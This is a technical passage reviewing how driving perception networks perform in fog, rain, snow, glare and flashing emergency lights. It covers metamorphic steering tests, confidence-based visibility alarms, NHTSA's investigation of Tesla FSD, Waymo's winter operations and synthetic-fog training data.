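Some training methods also improved one kind of performance but worsened another. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames than expected from their accuracy. However, they were less accurate on those frames, on average, than the same networks without this training.

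Taori and colleagues did not include changes of weather among their natural shifts, so their result does not directly settle the question for driving. Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison on ACDC comes closer. They found a good match for snow but poor matches for fog and darkness.

Taori and colleagues' results also help to explain when a clean score is informative. Standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the natural shift most like the standard test, a repeat collection of the same kinds of photograph. ACDC differs much more from the networks' training data, and clean scores did not predict performance on it.

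### Steering tests with altered weather

Some networks skip object detection and predict a steering angle directly from the camera image. Testing them on images altered to show different weather is difficult because nobody recorded how a driver would have steered in that weather. Software engineers handle such cases with metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce properly related outputs. For example, a program that calculates sines should return opposite values for x and −x, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value for either. For driving, testers assume that the steering angle on the same stretch of road should stay roughly the same when the weather changes.

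*DeepTest* (Yuchi Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea using simple image operations such as shifts, blur, and fog and rain filters, and found many cases where the predicted steering angle changed. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that few of the altered images looked like real driving scenes. The fog resembled a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain was just lines drawn over the picture. An erratic steering angle might therefore be caused by the unrealistic image rather than by a fault in the network.

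DeepRoad replaced the filters with a GAN trained on 2,000 frames of online video showing heavy snow and rain. It used the GAN to change the weather in sunny motorway recordings released by the online school Udacity, and tested three steering networks from Udacity's public competition. It then counted the images for which the predicted steering angle changed by more than a chosen limit.

| Steering network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
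|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman's output changed least, although Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above it in the competition. But the inconsistency count compares two predictions with each other, not with the correct angle. A network that returned the same angle for every image would have no inconsistencies, so the result is not enough to show another case of a clear-weather ranking breaking down in bad weather.

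In rain, every change above 10° in Autumn's steering was also above 40°, which is a very large swing on a motorway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn performs poorly because it does not store earlier images, but the way the GAN made the test images may also be a cause. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent movement between one frame and the next, and the GAN altered each frame separately. If the generated rain changed the look of the road from frame to frame, it would have created false movement. Real rain also flickers, but not necessarily in the same way.

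The images were more convincing than DeepTest's, but Zhang and colleagues judged their realism by eye. A large change in steering shows that a network is sensitive to something in the altered image. Whether it would also fail in real rain depends on whether the alteration kept the road intact and resembled actual rain. People can check the road by inspecting the images that caused trouble and discarding those in which its edge has moved or vanished, but checking the resemblance to rain requires real recordings. Altered images are therefore most useful for finding suspicious cases with little effort, and the raw number of inconsistencies is a poor estimate of how often a car would steer wrongly.

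A driving simulator avoids part of this difficulty because its software records where every object is. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, placed pedestrians in simulated streets and varied the fog density. In thick fog, the detector DETR sometimes marked pedestrians where there were none, with confidence scores as high as 0.8. These were definite errors, unlike DeepRoad's inconsistencies, though real fog might not cause them.

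### Flashing emergency lights

Unusual light can cause failures that come and go within a second. By 2025, public records listed 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. *PaniCar* examined whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights might also disrupt object detection.

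Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four publicly available detectors on the recording. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with confidence steadily above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them, including the fairly recent YOLOv9, repeatedly dropped below 0.4. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the car would disappear from the output and reappear moments later.

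The lights appear to be the cause, because detector confidence changed in time with the flashing. In a recording from another camera, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same rate that a light sensor measured at the lamp. Darkness made the effect worse. At five metres, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, might have filled gaps in detection, but it did not.

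The effect also depended on the lamp. Faster R-CNN detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames with a blue lamp, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with a red and blue lamp. A test with a single type of emergency light could easily have missed the problem.

These results do not show what happened in the 16 crashes, because the team had Tesla's camera images but not its detection software, and the crash recordings were not public. However, the American road-safety regulator told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded inappropriately to flashing emergency lights.

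The team also tried to remove the weakness through further training. They added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night images from BDD100K, in one version with a hand-written program and in another with a GAN. They fine-tuned three detectors on each version and tested them on real videos of emergency vehicles. The average confidence of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.63 to 0.80 with the program's flashes and to 0.75 with the GAN's. For YOLOv3 it rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with either. For SSD it fell from 0.49 to 0.40 with the program's flashes and to 0.31 with the GAN's.

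Higher confidence does not guarantee higher accuracy, and the team did not report whether false alarms increased. The averages can also mislead. After training on hand-made flashes, YOLOv3 gave 89% of its detections a confidence above 0.5, up from 51%, but the share above 0.7 fell from 33% to 1%. Whether the training helped would depend on the manufacturer's confidence threshold. The original detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and the team did not fine-tune any on BDD100K without the flashes, so some or all of Faster R-CNN's improvement may have come from training on more traffic images.

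## Whether the system notices that it cannot see

A missed pedestrian is less dangerous if the car has already slowed down because its software detected poor visibility. The confidence score that a network attaches to each of its answers would be the simplest signal for slowing the car or alerting the driver, but in practice these scores don't fall reliably enough when the view becomes unreliable.

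### Why confidence scores make a poor alarm

A segmentation network first computes a raw score for each class at every pixel. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores, z, into positive shares that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network picks the class with the largest share, and engineers usually treat that share as its confidence. Suppose the raw scores at one pixel are 6 for car, 2 for road and 1 for building. The share for car is 403 / (403 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 0.98. If bad weather lowers each score by 5, to give 1, −3 and −4, the evidence for every class is much weaker, but the share for car is still 0.98 because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores.

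Real weather usually changes the differences too, and confidence often drops, as it did with the flashing emergency lights. But the formula doesn't guarantee a drop, and it assigns no share to "none of these". Training rarely corrects this, because annotators usually leave unreadable regions blank and training skips blank pixels, so the network gets few examples of when its confidence should be low.

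Object detectors have a further weakness, because they assign confidence scores only to the boxes they return. If a detector misses a car completely, it returns no box for it, so there is no low score to trigger a warning and the output looks the same as for an empty road.

Sakaridis and colleagues used ACDC to test whether networks have low confidence in the parts of an image that people cannot read. They counted a pixel as unreadable if annotators had changed or added its label after seeing the matching clear view and the video. Each network had to give every pixel a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The scoring program treated pixels below a chosen confidence threshold as marked unreadable by the network. Each mark raised the score if the pixel was unreadable and lowered it if people could read it. The program then averaged the results for thresholds across the whole range.

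With full confidence everywhere, a network marks nothing as unreadable and its score equals its ordinary mIoU. The results for DeepLabv3+, in percent, were:

| Source of the confidence values | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| The network's softmax shares | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| True masks of unreadable regions | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

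Using the networks' own confidence gave a worse result than ignoring confidence. Unfamiliar weather can't explain this, since these networks had trained on ACDC's bad-weather images. Using the true masks, which stand in for a perfect alarm, improved the result most at night, by almost 8 points.

The test may understate how useful softmax is for finding a network's own errors, though. A readable pixel with the correct label and a confidence of 0.7 counts as a mistake at 30% of the thresholds, but an engineer could avoid most of these mistakes by choosing a single low threshold. The test also gives no credit for low confidence when a network misreads something that is plain to a person.

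### Other ways to detect poor visibility

One alternative is a separate detector of unfamiliar input. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the typical values of its internal signals. On the road, software measures how far the signals from the current image are from those values. Suppose a signal that responds to edges averages 5 over a clear image, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from one image to the next. A foggy image with an average of 2 is six standard deviations below the mean. An alarm set at three standard deviations below the mean would catch it. If the values for clear images follow a normal distribution, the alarm would also go off on about one clear image in 740.

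Unfamiliar images aren't always hard to read. A system that detects unfamiliarity could flag an oddly painted building in perfect weather. It could also fail to flag a dark road where a pedestrian is invisible, if its training set contained many night images. Sakaridis and colleagues instead trained a detector directly on examples of unreadable regions, using ACDC's masks and an existing network with a separate output for outliers. The network scored 52.0% with its learned confidence and 53.0% with full confidence everywhere.

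A visibility estimator measures the weather itself. Suppose a lane marking 20 metres away is 60 brightness steps lighter than the asphalt, and an identical marking 60 metres away is only 30 steps lighter. Fog has halved the difference over 40 metres, so by Koschmieder's law the extinction coefficient β is ln 2 / 40, or 0.017 per metre, and visibility is about 173 metres. If tests show that the detector needs 30% of an object's clear-air contrast, it can detect objects up to about 70 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within that distance from about 77 kilometres per hour, so the system should drive no faster than that.

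This calculation assumes uniform fog in daylight. Low sun may leave most of the picture sharp and hide only the car directly ahead, so glare needs a different test, such as a search for saturated pixels along the planned path.

Vehicles with several kinds of sensor can also compare their detections. The software projects each radar or lidar detection into the camera image and checks whether the camera network has found an object there. If radar keeps detecting something that the camera network doesn't, the car can slow down before establishing which is right. The mismatch may be a false alarm, since heavy rain produces false radar detections and fog produces false lidar points. The comparison also can't reveal a pedestrian that both sensors miss. Several cameras facing the same fog are especially likely to miss the same object.

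The simplest safeguard is to limit where and when a system may drive. Its developers set the permitted roads, speeds and weather in advance, and software checks forecasts and sensor readings against them. Outside those limits, the system does not start, slows down, stops somewhere safe or hands control to a driver. Operators can use a forecast to keep a fleet off the road during a blizzard, but it won't predict a dust cloud behind a lorry. The vehicle has to detect that change itself, early enough for a driver to take over, because a one-second warning at 30 metres per second gives the driver only 30 metres.

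### The American investigation of Tesla's warnings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's cars give such a warning in time. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and that the driver must supervise constantly. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

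Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as explaining that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. As part of the change, Tesla added software to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

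By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

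Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The count of nine may be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes.

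On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to Engineering Analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The analysis's opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the updated detector and adds six recent, potentially related incidents for analysis.

On 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it had used to train and test two versions of the software, and how often each gave a correct or false alarm. It also asked about the delay between poor visibility and an alert, and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. The regulator requested background on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits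 of cameras alone, though the title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Most of Tesla's technical case is confidential. In Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a company lawyer asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of Tesla's first response from the public, partly because competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

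On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If this means using raw sensor values before ordinary image processing, it could preserve detail that processing would discard, but it could not recover an edge between two fully saturated areas. The July letter also quotes public posts in which Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteouts and Musk wrote that it can operate in all conditions. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

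Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the crash details and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The answers about training data were still due in August. An Engineering Analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as under way. Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) claim improved speed handling in bad weather and 25 times better performance on critical interventions, though the second claim is not specific to bad weather.

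The investigation's findings do not settle what caused any of the crashes. The cameras may have recorded too little to show the vehicle ahead, or the network may have missed a vehicle that was visible in the images. Late warnings and inattentive drivers may also have contributed. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance that cars drove on FSD in similar conditions. People also crash in fog and glare without driver assistance. The July letter includes a request for monthly mileage, but not for mileage by weather.

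### Waymo's account of winter driving

Waymo's driverless taxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that the sensors complement one another in bad weather and that an automatic system with heating elements keeps them clean. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, then adjusts speed and braking. The vehicles also share weather observations with the rest of the local fleet.

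By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, northern Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. It also tested loss of grip on closed courses and used simulation for rarer events, such as an exceptional snowfall in New Orleans. The company says it sets clear guidelines for when its vehicles will operate in local conditions.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no error rates or visibility limits. It describes more independent ways to notice a bad view than cameras alone provide, but not how often those checks succeed. Unlike Teslas, Waymo's cars have no driver who must take over, so they have to slow down or stop by themselves.

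### What more training images could change

Training on more bad-weather images could help prevent crashes like one where the vehicle ahead was faint but still present in the recording. It could also improve a visibility detector. Synthetic images may be well suited to this because a program that adds fog to a clear photograph sets the visibility, so it can label the image with the correct value automatically. The detector would still need to be tested on real fog.

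Extra training images could also weaken an alarm that responds to unfamiliar scenes. Once the training data includes thousands of foggy scenes, fog would no longer be unfamiliar, and the alarm might not go off even in fog too dense for the network to see through. A team that adds such images should retest the alarm along with the main network.

No training set can restore the difference between two saturated pixels or add a radar to a car. False alarms would also remain a problem. If visibility is poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, a detector that catches 95 of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of the clear ones gives 999 false alarms for 95 correct ones. Better training could improve both rates, but the manufacturer would still have to choose a threshold by deciding how many false alarms drivers should tolerate. A driver who had sat through hundreds of them might ignore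 a correct one.

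## Hand-built synthetic data: weather models, image filters and simulators

Hand-built synthetic data follows rules people wrote, rather than patterns a GAN or diffusion model learned. The simplest methods apply a filter to a photograph. Physics-based rendering also accounts for the distance to each part of the scene, and a full simulator draws the entire scene from 3D models. All these methods supply labels with almost no extra work, but each omits some of what real weather does to an image.

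### Filters laid over a photograph

A fog filter mixes every pixel with pale grey, often in proportions that follow a random, cloud-like pattern. A darkness filter multiplies the pixel values by a number below one and may add noise. A rain filter draws slanted lines across the picture and blurs it slightly. These filters take only the photograph as input and run in a fraction of a second. They don't move anything in the picture, so the original bounding boxes and pixel labels still fit.

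Filters don't account for distance. If a filter mixes every pixel half and half with grey, a car 10 metres away and a car 100 metres away both keep 50% of their contrast. In real fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the nearer car would keep 82% and the farther one 14%. A network trained on the filtered pictures therefore learns from nearby cars that are too faint and distant cars that are too clear. This may be one reason Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores in filter-made fog were a poor guide to scores in real fog.

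Filters also leave a scene's light sources and reflections unchanged. A darkened daytime photograph has no lit headlights or windows, and its shadows still come from the sun. Drawing rain streaks over a dry street doesn't add the reflections of wet asphalt.

### Rendering fog onto real photographs

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who later created ACDC, built the best-known set of rendered fog images, Foggy Cityscapes. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), they added fog to Cityscapes using Koschmieder's law, which requires the distance to the scene at every pixel and the brightness of the fog.

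Cityscapes has two side-by-side views of each scene, so software can estimate distance from how far an object shifts between them. The estimates contain errors and large holes. The program discards any pixel whose colour differs too much between the two views. It then divides the picture into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and treats each patch as a flat surface. If at least 60% of a patch has usable distances, the program fits a plane to them. Otherwise, it uses the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour.

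The program uses the completed distances to calculate how much light gets through the fog at each pixel, then smooths the result without blurring across the edges of objects. It takes the fog's brightness from a pixel in the sky and blends the photograph with the fog. The team made versions with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

Most Cityscapes scenes have strong sunlight and sharp shadows, which remain under the synthetic fog and make it look wrong. The team therefore kept only overcast scenes in which the program had taken the fog's brightness from a real patch of sky. This left 498 of the 2,975 training images that have detailed labels. The team also added fog to another 20,000 images without selecting them this way, accepting lower quality in return for more variety.

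All the pixel labels and boxes carry over from the clear photographs. Assion and colleagues' A-BDD reuses the labels of BDD100K in the same way for synthetic rain, fog, overcast skies and glare. But synthetic fog can hide an object that is still labelled. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps only 0.25% of its contrast. Even the difference between pure black and pure white would shrink to less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Training still penalises the network for not finding the hidden car, which could encourage false alarms. Engineers can avoid this by deleting the labels of objects that the fog hides, since the program that adds the fog calculates how much contrast remains.

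Mohamed and Huang describe later programs that vary the fog's density with smooth random patterns or with height above the ground, rather than treating it as uniform. Others calculate how light scatters in every direction, which takes a lot of memory and time. For rain, Halder and colleagues' program also draws individual streaks and calculates their brightness from the surrounding scene, but it leaves the road looking dry.

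### Early gains on real fog

To test whether the images helped, the Foggy Cityscapes team collected 101 real foggy pictures, called Foggy Driving. They took 51 with a phone around Zurich and found the other 50 on the web. Dilation10, a segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored an mIoU of 34.9% on this set. Further training on the 498 images with synthetic fog raised the score to 37.8%.

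Better rendering raised the score. The network reached only 36.2% when the program filled each hole in the distance map with the nearest known value, and 36.8% when the program filled the holes with planes but skipped the final smoothing. The training settings mattered at least as much. All of these scores come from training in which the adjustments to the network shrank over time. With adjustments of constant size, the best synthetic images gave 34.4%, slightly below the clear-weather baseline.

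The team also tried removing fog from the pictures instead of training the network to cope with it. They ran three haze-removal programs on both the training and test images. With synthetic fog at a visibility of 300 metres, the scores were between 36.6% and 37.4%, slightly below the 37.8% without haze removal. With lighter synthetic fog, one of the programs raised the score from 37.6% to 38.3%, but the other two lowered it. Adding fog is easier to compute than removing it, so it probably introduces fewer errors.

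RefineNet, a newer network, scored 44.3% on the real pictures without any foggy training images. Switching networks thus raised the score about three times as much as synthetic fog had raised Dilation10's. Synthetic fog raised RefineNet's score to 46.3%, and adding the 20,000 other foggy images raised it to 49.7%. People had not labelled these images in detail, so a network labelled the clear version of each picture, and RefineNet learned to give the foggy version the same labels.

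The results for object detection were mixed. On the 33 real pictures with detailed labels, Fast R-CNN's average precision for cars rose from 30.5% to 35.3% after training on light synthetic fog. For people, who were already harder to detect, it stayed at 10.3%, although the pictures contained 236 of them.

The team compared each network with its original version, not with one given the same extra training on clear copies of the images, so some of the improvement could have come from further training on overcast streets. The 101 pictures from phones and websites are also a small sample, especially for a score in which a rare class counts as much as the road.

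### Dense fog and the help of unlabelled pictures

Synthetic fog helped less on scenes with thick real fog. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) compared two densities of synthetic fog for training RefineNet and tested it on dense real fog. The lighter synthetic fog gave consistently better results, even though the denser fog was closer to the test visibility. This may be because rendering errors grow as the fog thickens.

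*Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) extended the method with 3,808 real foggy images from in and around Zurich. People labelled only 40 of them, all showing dense fog, for testing. The training procedure, CMAda, used other images from the collection without human labels.

The two-stage version of CMAda first trains RefineNet on light synthetic fog. The network then labels 1,556 real images of light fog, where it makes fewer mistakes than in dense fog. Finally, it trains on those images together with dense synthetic fog, whose labels come from Cityscapes. The real images show how fog varies across a scene, while the synthetic ones provide correct labels and the right density.

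The researchers sorted the real images by fog density using a separate network trained on synthetic fog, for which they knew the exact value of β. When people judged which of two real images was foggier, their answers matched the network's ranking in 89.3% of 10,400 pairs. The test excluded pairs with similar fog density, but it is still good evidence that synthetic fog can train a visibility estimator that works on real fog, even where it does little for segmentation.

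RefineNet's mIoU scores (in percent) on three sets of real images show what each part contributed. The 21 dense-fog images are among the 101 in Foggy Driving.

| Training added to clear Cityscapes | Zurich, 40 dense images | Foggy Driving, 21 dense images | Foggy Driving, all 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 35.8 | 44.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 35.7 | 35.9 | 46.3 |
| Improved synthetic fog | 36.3 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
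| Real light fog, no human labels | 38.9 | 36.6 | 46.0 |
| Improved synthetic and real fog, two stages | 42.9 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Improved synthetic and thickened real fog, three stages | 46.8 | 43.0 | 49.8 |

On the 40 Zurich images, synthetic fog alone added less than two points, unlabelled real fog added about four, and the two together added more than eight. The synthetic images therefore helped more when combined with real fog images than they did alone.

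The last row of the table shows the effect of making light real fog look denser. The program moved every pixel towards the fog's colour by the same proportion, regardless of distance. This is the simple filter described earlier, but applied here to pictures in which real fog has already faded the distant objects. It raised the three-stage score on the Zurich images from 43.7% to 46.8%.

Later work improved results further on the same test images. *FIFO* (2022) trained a lighter version of RefineNet to produce internal signals that fog affects as little as possible. The model's score on the Zurich set rose from 28.5% to 48.4%.

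### The check on ACDC

ACDC made a harder test possible, with 500 foggy test images from many places. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes and a CMAda model that had also used unlabelled fog from Zurich. These are their scores for fog, in percent, with some of the 19 classes:

| Class | Clear Cityscapes only | Foggy Cityscapes | CMAda, with real unlabelled fog |
|---|---|---|---|
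| Road | 64.4 | 72.3 | 81.7 |
| Building | 69.6 | 74.4 | 72.8 |
| Vegetation | 71.1 | 58.0 | 80.5 |
| Sky | 93.9 | 77.9 | 95.3 |
| Person | 27.4 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| Rider | 19.2 | 5.3 | 12.7 |
| Car | 72.7 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| All 19 classes (mIoU) | 46.4 | 45.6 | 51.2 |

The comparison is fair only if all three models use the same network. The clear-weather model is RefineNet. The ACDC results list the other two by training method, but both are very probably RefineNet as well. The CMAda papers used RefineNet throughout, and in the 2019 paper the Foggy Cityscapes method has the same three scores as RefineNet trained on those images. Its 46.3% on Foggy Driving also matches the 2017 figure.

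The two-point gain on Foggy Driving became a 0.8-point loss on a larger, harder test. A loss that small could come from chance in training, so the result is better evidence that synthetic fog didn't help than that it did harm.

The average also hides large changes in both directions. Three classes (sky, vegetation and rider) each lost more than 13 points, while across the other 16, the model trained on synthetic fog scored an average of 1.8 points higher. The rider score is unstable because foggy pictures contain few riders, but sky and vegetation cover large areas. One possible explanation for their losses is that distant trees fade into the sky in synthetic fog but keep the label "vegetation", so the network may learn to label plain grey areas as vegetation. Labelling sky as vegetation lowers the scores of both classes.

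Adding unlabelled real fog images brought the score to 51.2%, 4.8 points above the clear-weather baseline, and removed the losses in sky and vegetation. Some of this gain may have come from the network adapting to the camera and the streets rather than to fog, because the Zurich images and ACDC come from the same country and the same model of camera, a GoPro Hero 5. Consistent with this, the CMAda model improved by 3 points on ACDC's night images and by more than 4 on its snow images, although it had trained on neither. But it also improved on Foggy Driving, whose pictures came from other cameras, so adapting to the camera probably does not explain the whole gain.

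### Clear2Fog and the effect of real fine-tuning images

By 2026, researchers could render fog on far more images. Mohamed and Huang's program, Clear2Fog, estimates distance from a single photograph, so it doesn't need a second camera or lidar. This takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 25.7 for the lidar-assisted alternative they tested. At those speeds, the 270,000 Waymo images in their study would take about three and a half days on one graphics processor instead of 80.

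The program takes the fog's brightness from pixels more than 1,000 metres away, so that it doesn't sample a white building instead of the sky. It then removes any colour, because a clear blue sky would otherwise produce blue fog, and keeps the brightness within the range found in real fog. Unlike the Foggy Cityscapes team, Mohamed and Huang didn't exclude sunny scenes from their clear daytime images, and they list removing shadows as future work.

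They made one training set with a uniform visibility of 150 metres and another with visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They also tested Multifog KITTI, an older set of 7,481 synthetic foggy images based on the German driving dataset KITTI. The full results, in mAP on real images drawn from the set of 1,140, show which comparisons are missing:

| Earlier training images | Real fog, no further training | After real fog, default steps | After real fog, tenfold steps |
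|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.0653 | not reported | not reported |
| Waymo, uniform synthetic fog | 0.0630 | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| Waymo, mixed synthetic fog | 0.0590 | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| KITTI, clear | 0.0603 | not reported | not reported |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.0597 | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |
| None (real fog only) | not applicable | 0.2553 | not reported |

When the training data included no real fog, no set of synthetic images beat its clear-weather baseline. The differences are small, and every model did so badly that the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

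Fine-tuning on real fog at the default step size produced negative transfer for all three synthetic sets. Mohamed and Huang suggest that the steps were too small for the networks to unlearn the peculiarities of synthetic fog. They tried step sizes from a hundredth of the default to more than fifty times it. Steps smaller than the default gave much worse results, up to 40% below the real-only model. Steps ten times the default worked best, and training broke down at fifty times or more.

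The real-only model did not get the same search. With steps ten times larger, it might also have reached 0.26 or more, which would erase most of the claimed gain. The poor results at small steps also don't show what caused the negative transfer, because any network learns little from new images if its adjustments are too small.

The researchers also compared the step sizes on the test images, which tends to overstate how well the best one performs. Choosing the step size on the validation images they had set aside would have avoided this problem.

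Much of the remaining difference could be due to chance. The test set used after fine-tuning has about 170 images, with perhaps 500 labelled objects, and the mAP averages the scores for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. If the set contains 30 cyclists, a network that finds one more of them, with a well-placed box and no extra false alarms, gains about 0.033 in that class and 0.011 in the mAP. The largest gain over the real-only model is 0.0117, with Multifog KITTI.

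Repeating the training with different random seeds can also change the result by about this much. In a related experiment with KITTI images, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.0107 to 0.0139 for networks trained on synthetic fog. For the fine-tuning results, the paper gives one seed in its description of the method but three in its results. A single study of this size can show that synthetic fog brought no large, dependable gain in this setting, but not that tenfold steps make synthetic fog useful or that negative transfer is the normal outcome.

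The results in synthetic fog were much steadier. Networks trained on three-quarters of the mixed-density images did nearly as well as networks trained on the full uniform set, scoring 0.3027 against 0.3046 on mixed-density fog. Mohamed and Huang conclude that variety can reduce the number of images needed. But on real fog, networks trained on the full mixed set did slightly worse than those trained on the full uniform set until the researchers fine-tuned both.

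Training only on foggy images also made the detector less accurate in clear weather. On clear Waymo images, it scored 0.3350 when trained on clear images, 0.2927 when trained on uniform fog and 0.3079 when trained on mixed fog. A car has to work in both conditions, so a practical training set would include clear images too.

### Realism for people and for detectors

Mohamed and Huang also examined whether more realistic fog makes better training images. They first showed 22 people without specialist training a clear KITTI photograph and two foggy versions of it with the same visibility, one from Clear2Fog and one from Multifog KITTI. The participants each judged 20 scenes and chose Clear2Fog as more realistic in 409 of the 440 choices (92.95%).

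Clear2Fog's more convincing images did not produce better detectors. The researchers gave both methods the same distance estimates, trained a detector on each set of images, and fine-tuned it on real fog. Detectors trained on the rival's images averaged 0.2787, compared with 0.2720 for Clear2Fog with mixed fog and 0.2587 with uniform fog. The results of repeated runs overlapped, so the rival was not clearly better.

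The participants may have noticed features that matter little to a detector, such as a blue tint or a strangely clear sky. A detector depends more on how edges and textures fade around a car. The shared distance estimates may also have removed much of the difference that people saw, since the participants had judged the original Multifog images. In either case, a realism rating doesn't show whether images will help in training.

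Multifog KITTI also led to the best result in the step-size experiment, despite having 36 times fewer images than the Waymo sets. KITTI's German streets may resemble the real test images more closely than Waymo's American ones do. Multifog KITTI's fog is also denser, with visibilities of 20 to 80 metres. The experiment can't show which difference explains the result, but it suggests that the choice of original photographs can matter as much as the quality or amount of synthetic fog.

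### Simulated fog and snow for lidar

Lidar fog is in some ways easier to simulate than camera fog. Each clear scan already contains distances, and the sensor supplies its own light, so the program doesn't have to estimate depth or account for shadows and the colour of the sky. Clear2Fog uses the method that Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues published in 2021.

For every point in a clear scan, the program calculates one echo from the solid surface and another from the fog droplets along the beam. If the surface's echo is stronger, the point stays where it was but becomes fainter. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point to where that echo peaks.

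The three-dimensional boxes carry over from the clear scan, but some may end up with no points in them. Engineers can count the points in each box and remove the empty ones. The method assumes uniform fog and keeps a single echo for each beam, so it omits drifting patches of fog and the weaker echoes that some sensors can record.

Hahner and colleagues' 2022 snowfall simulation scatters virtual flakes around the sensor and calculates which beams they block. It also weakens the echoes from the ground to imitate a wet road. Both simulations produced training data that improved three-dimensional detection on the real fog and snow in Bijelic and colleagues' recordings, compared with training on clear scans alone. The clear scans came from the same recordings, so the sensor and region stayed the same. The gains are therefore easier to attribute to the simulated weather than those in the Clear2Fog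 experiments, where the camera and continent also changed.

Mohamed and Huang trained and tested their detectors on camera images only, so their results don't cover the lidar half of their program.

### Full simulators

A full simulator creates images without starting from a photograph. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a video-game engine, the user chooses a virtual town, adds vehicles and pedestrians, and sets the sun's height and the amount of cloud, fog, rain and puddles. The software moves the traffic, calculates the view from a virtual camera, and saves it as an image.

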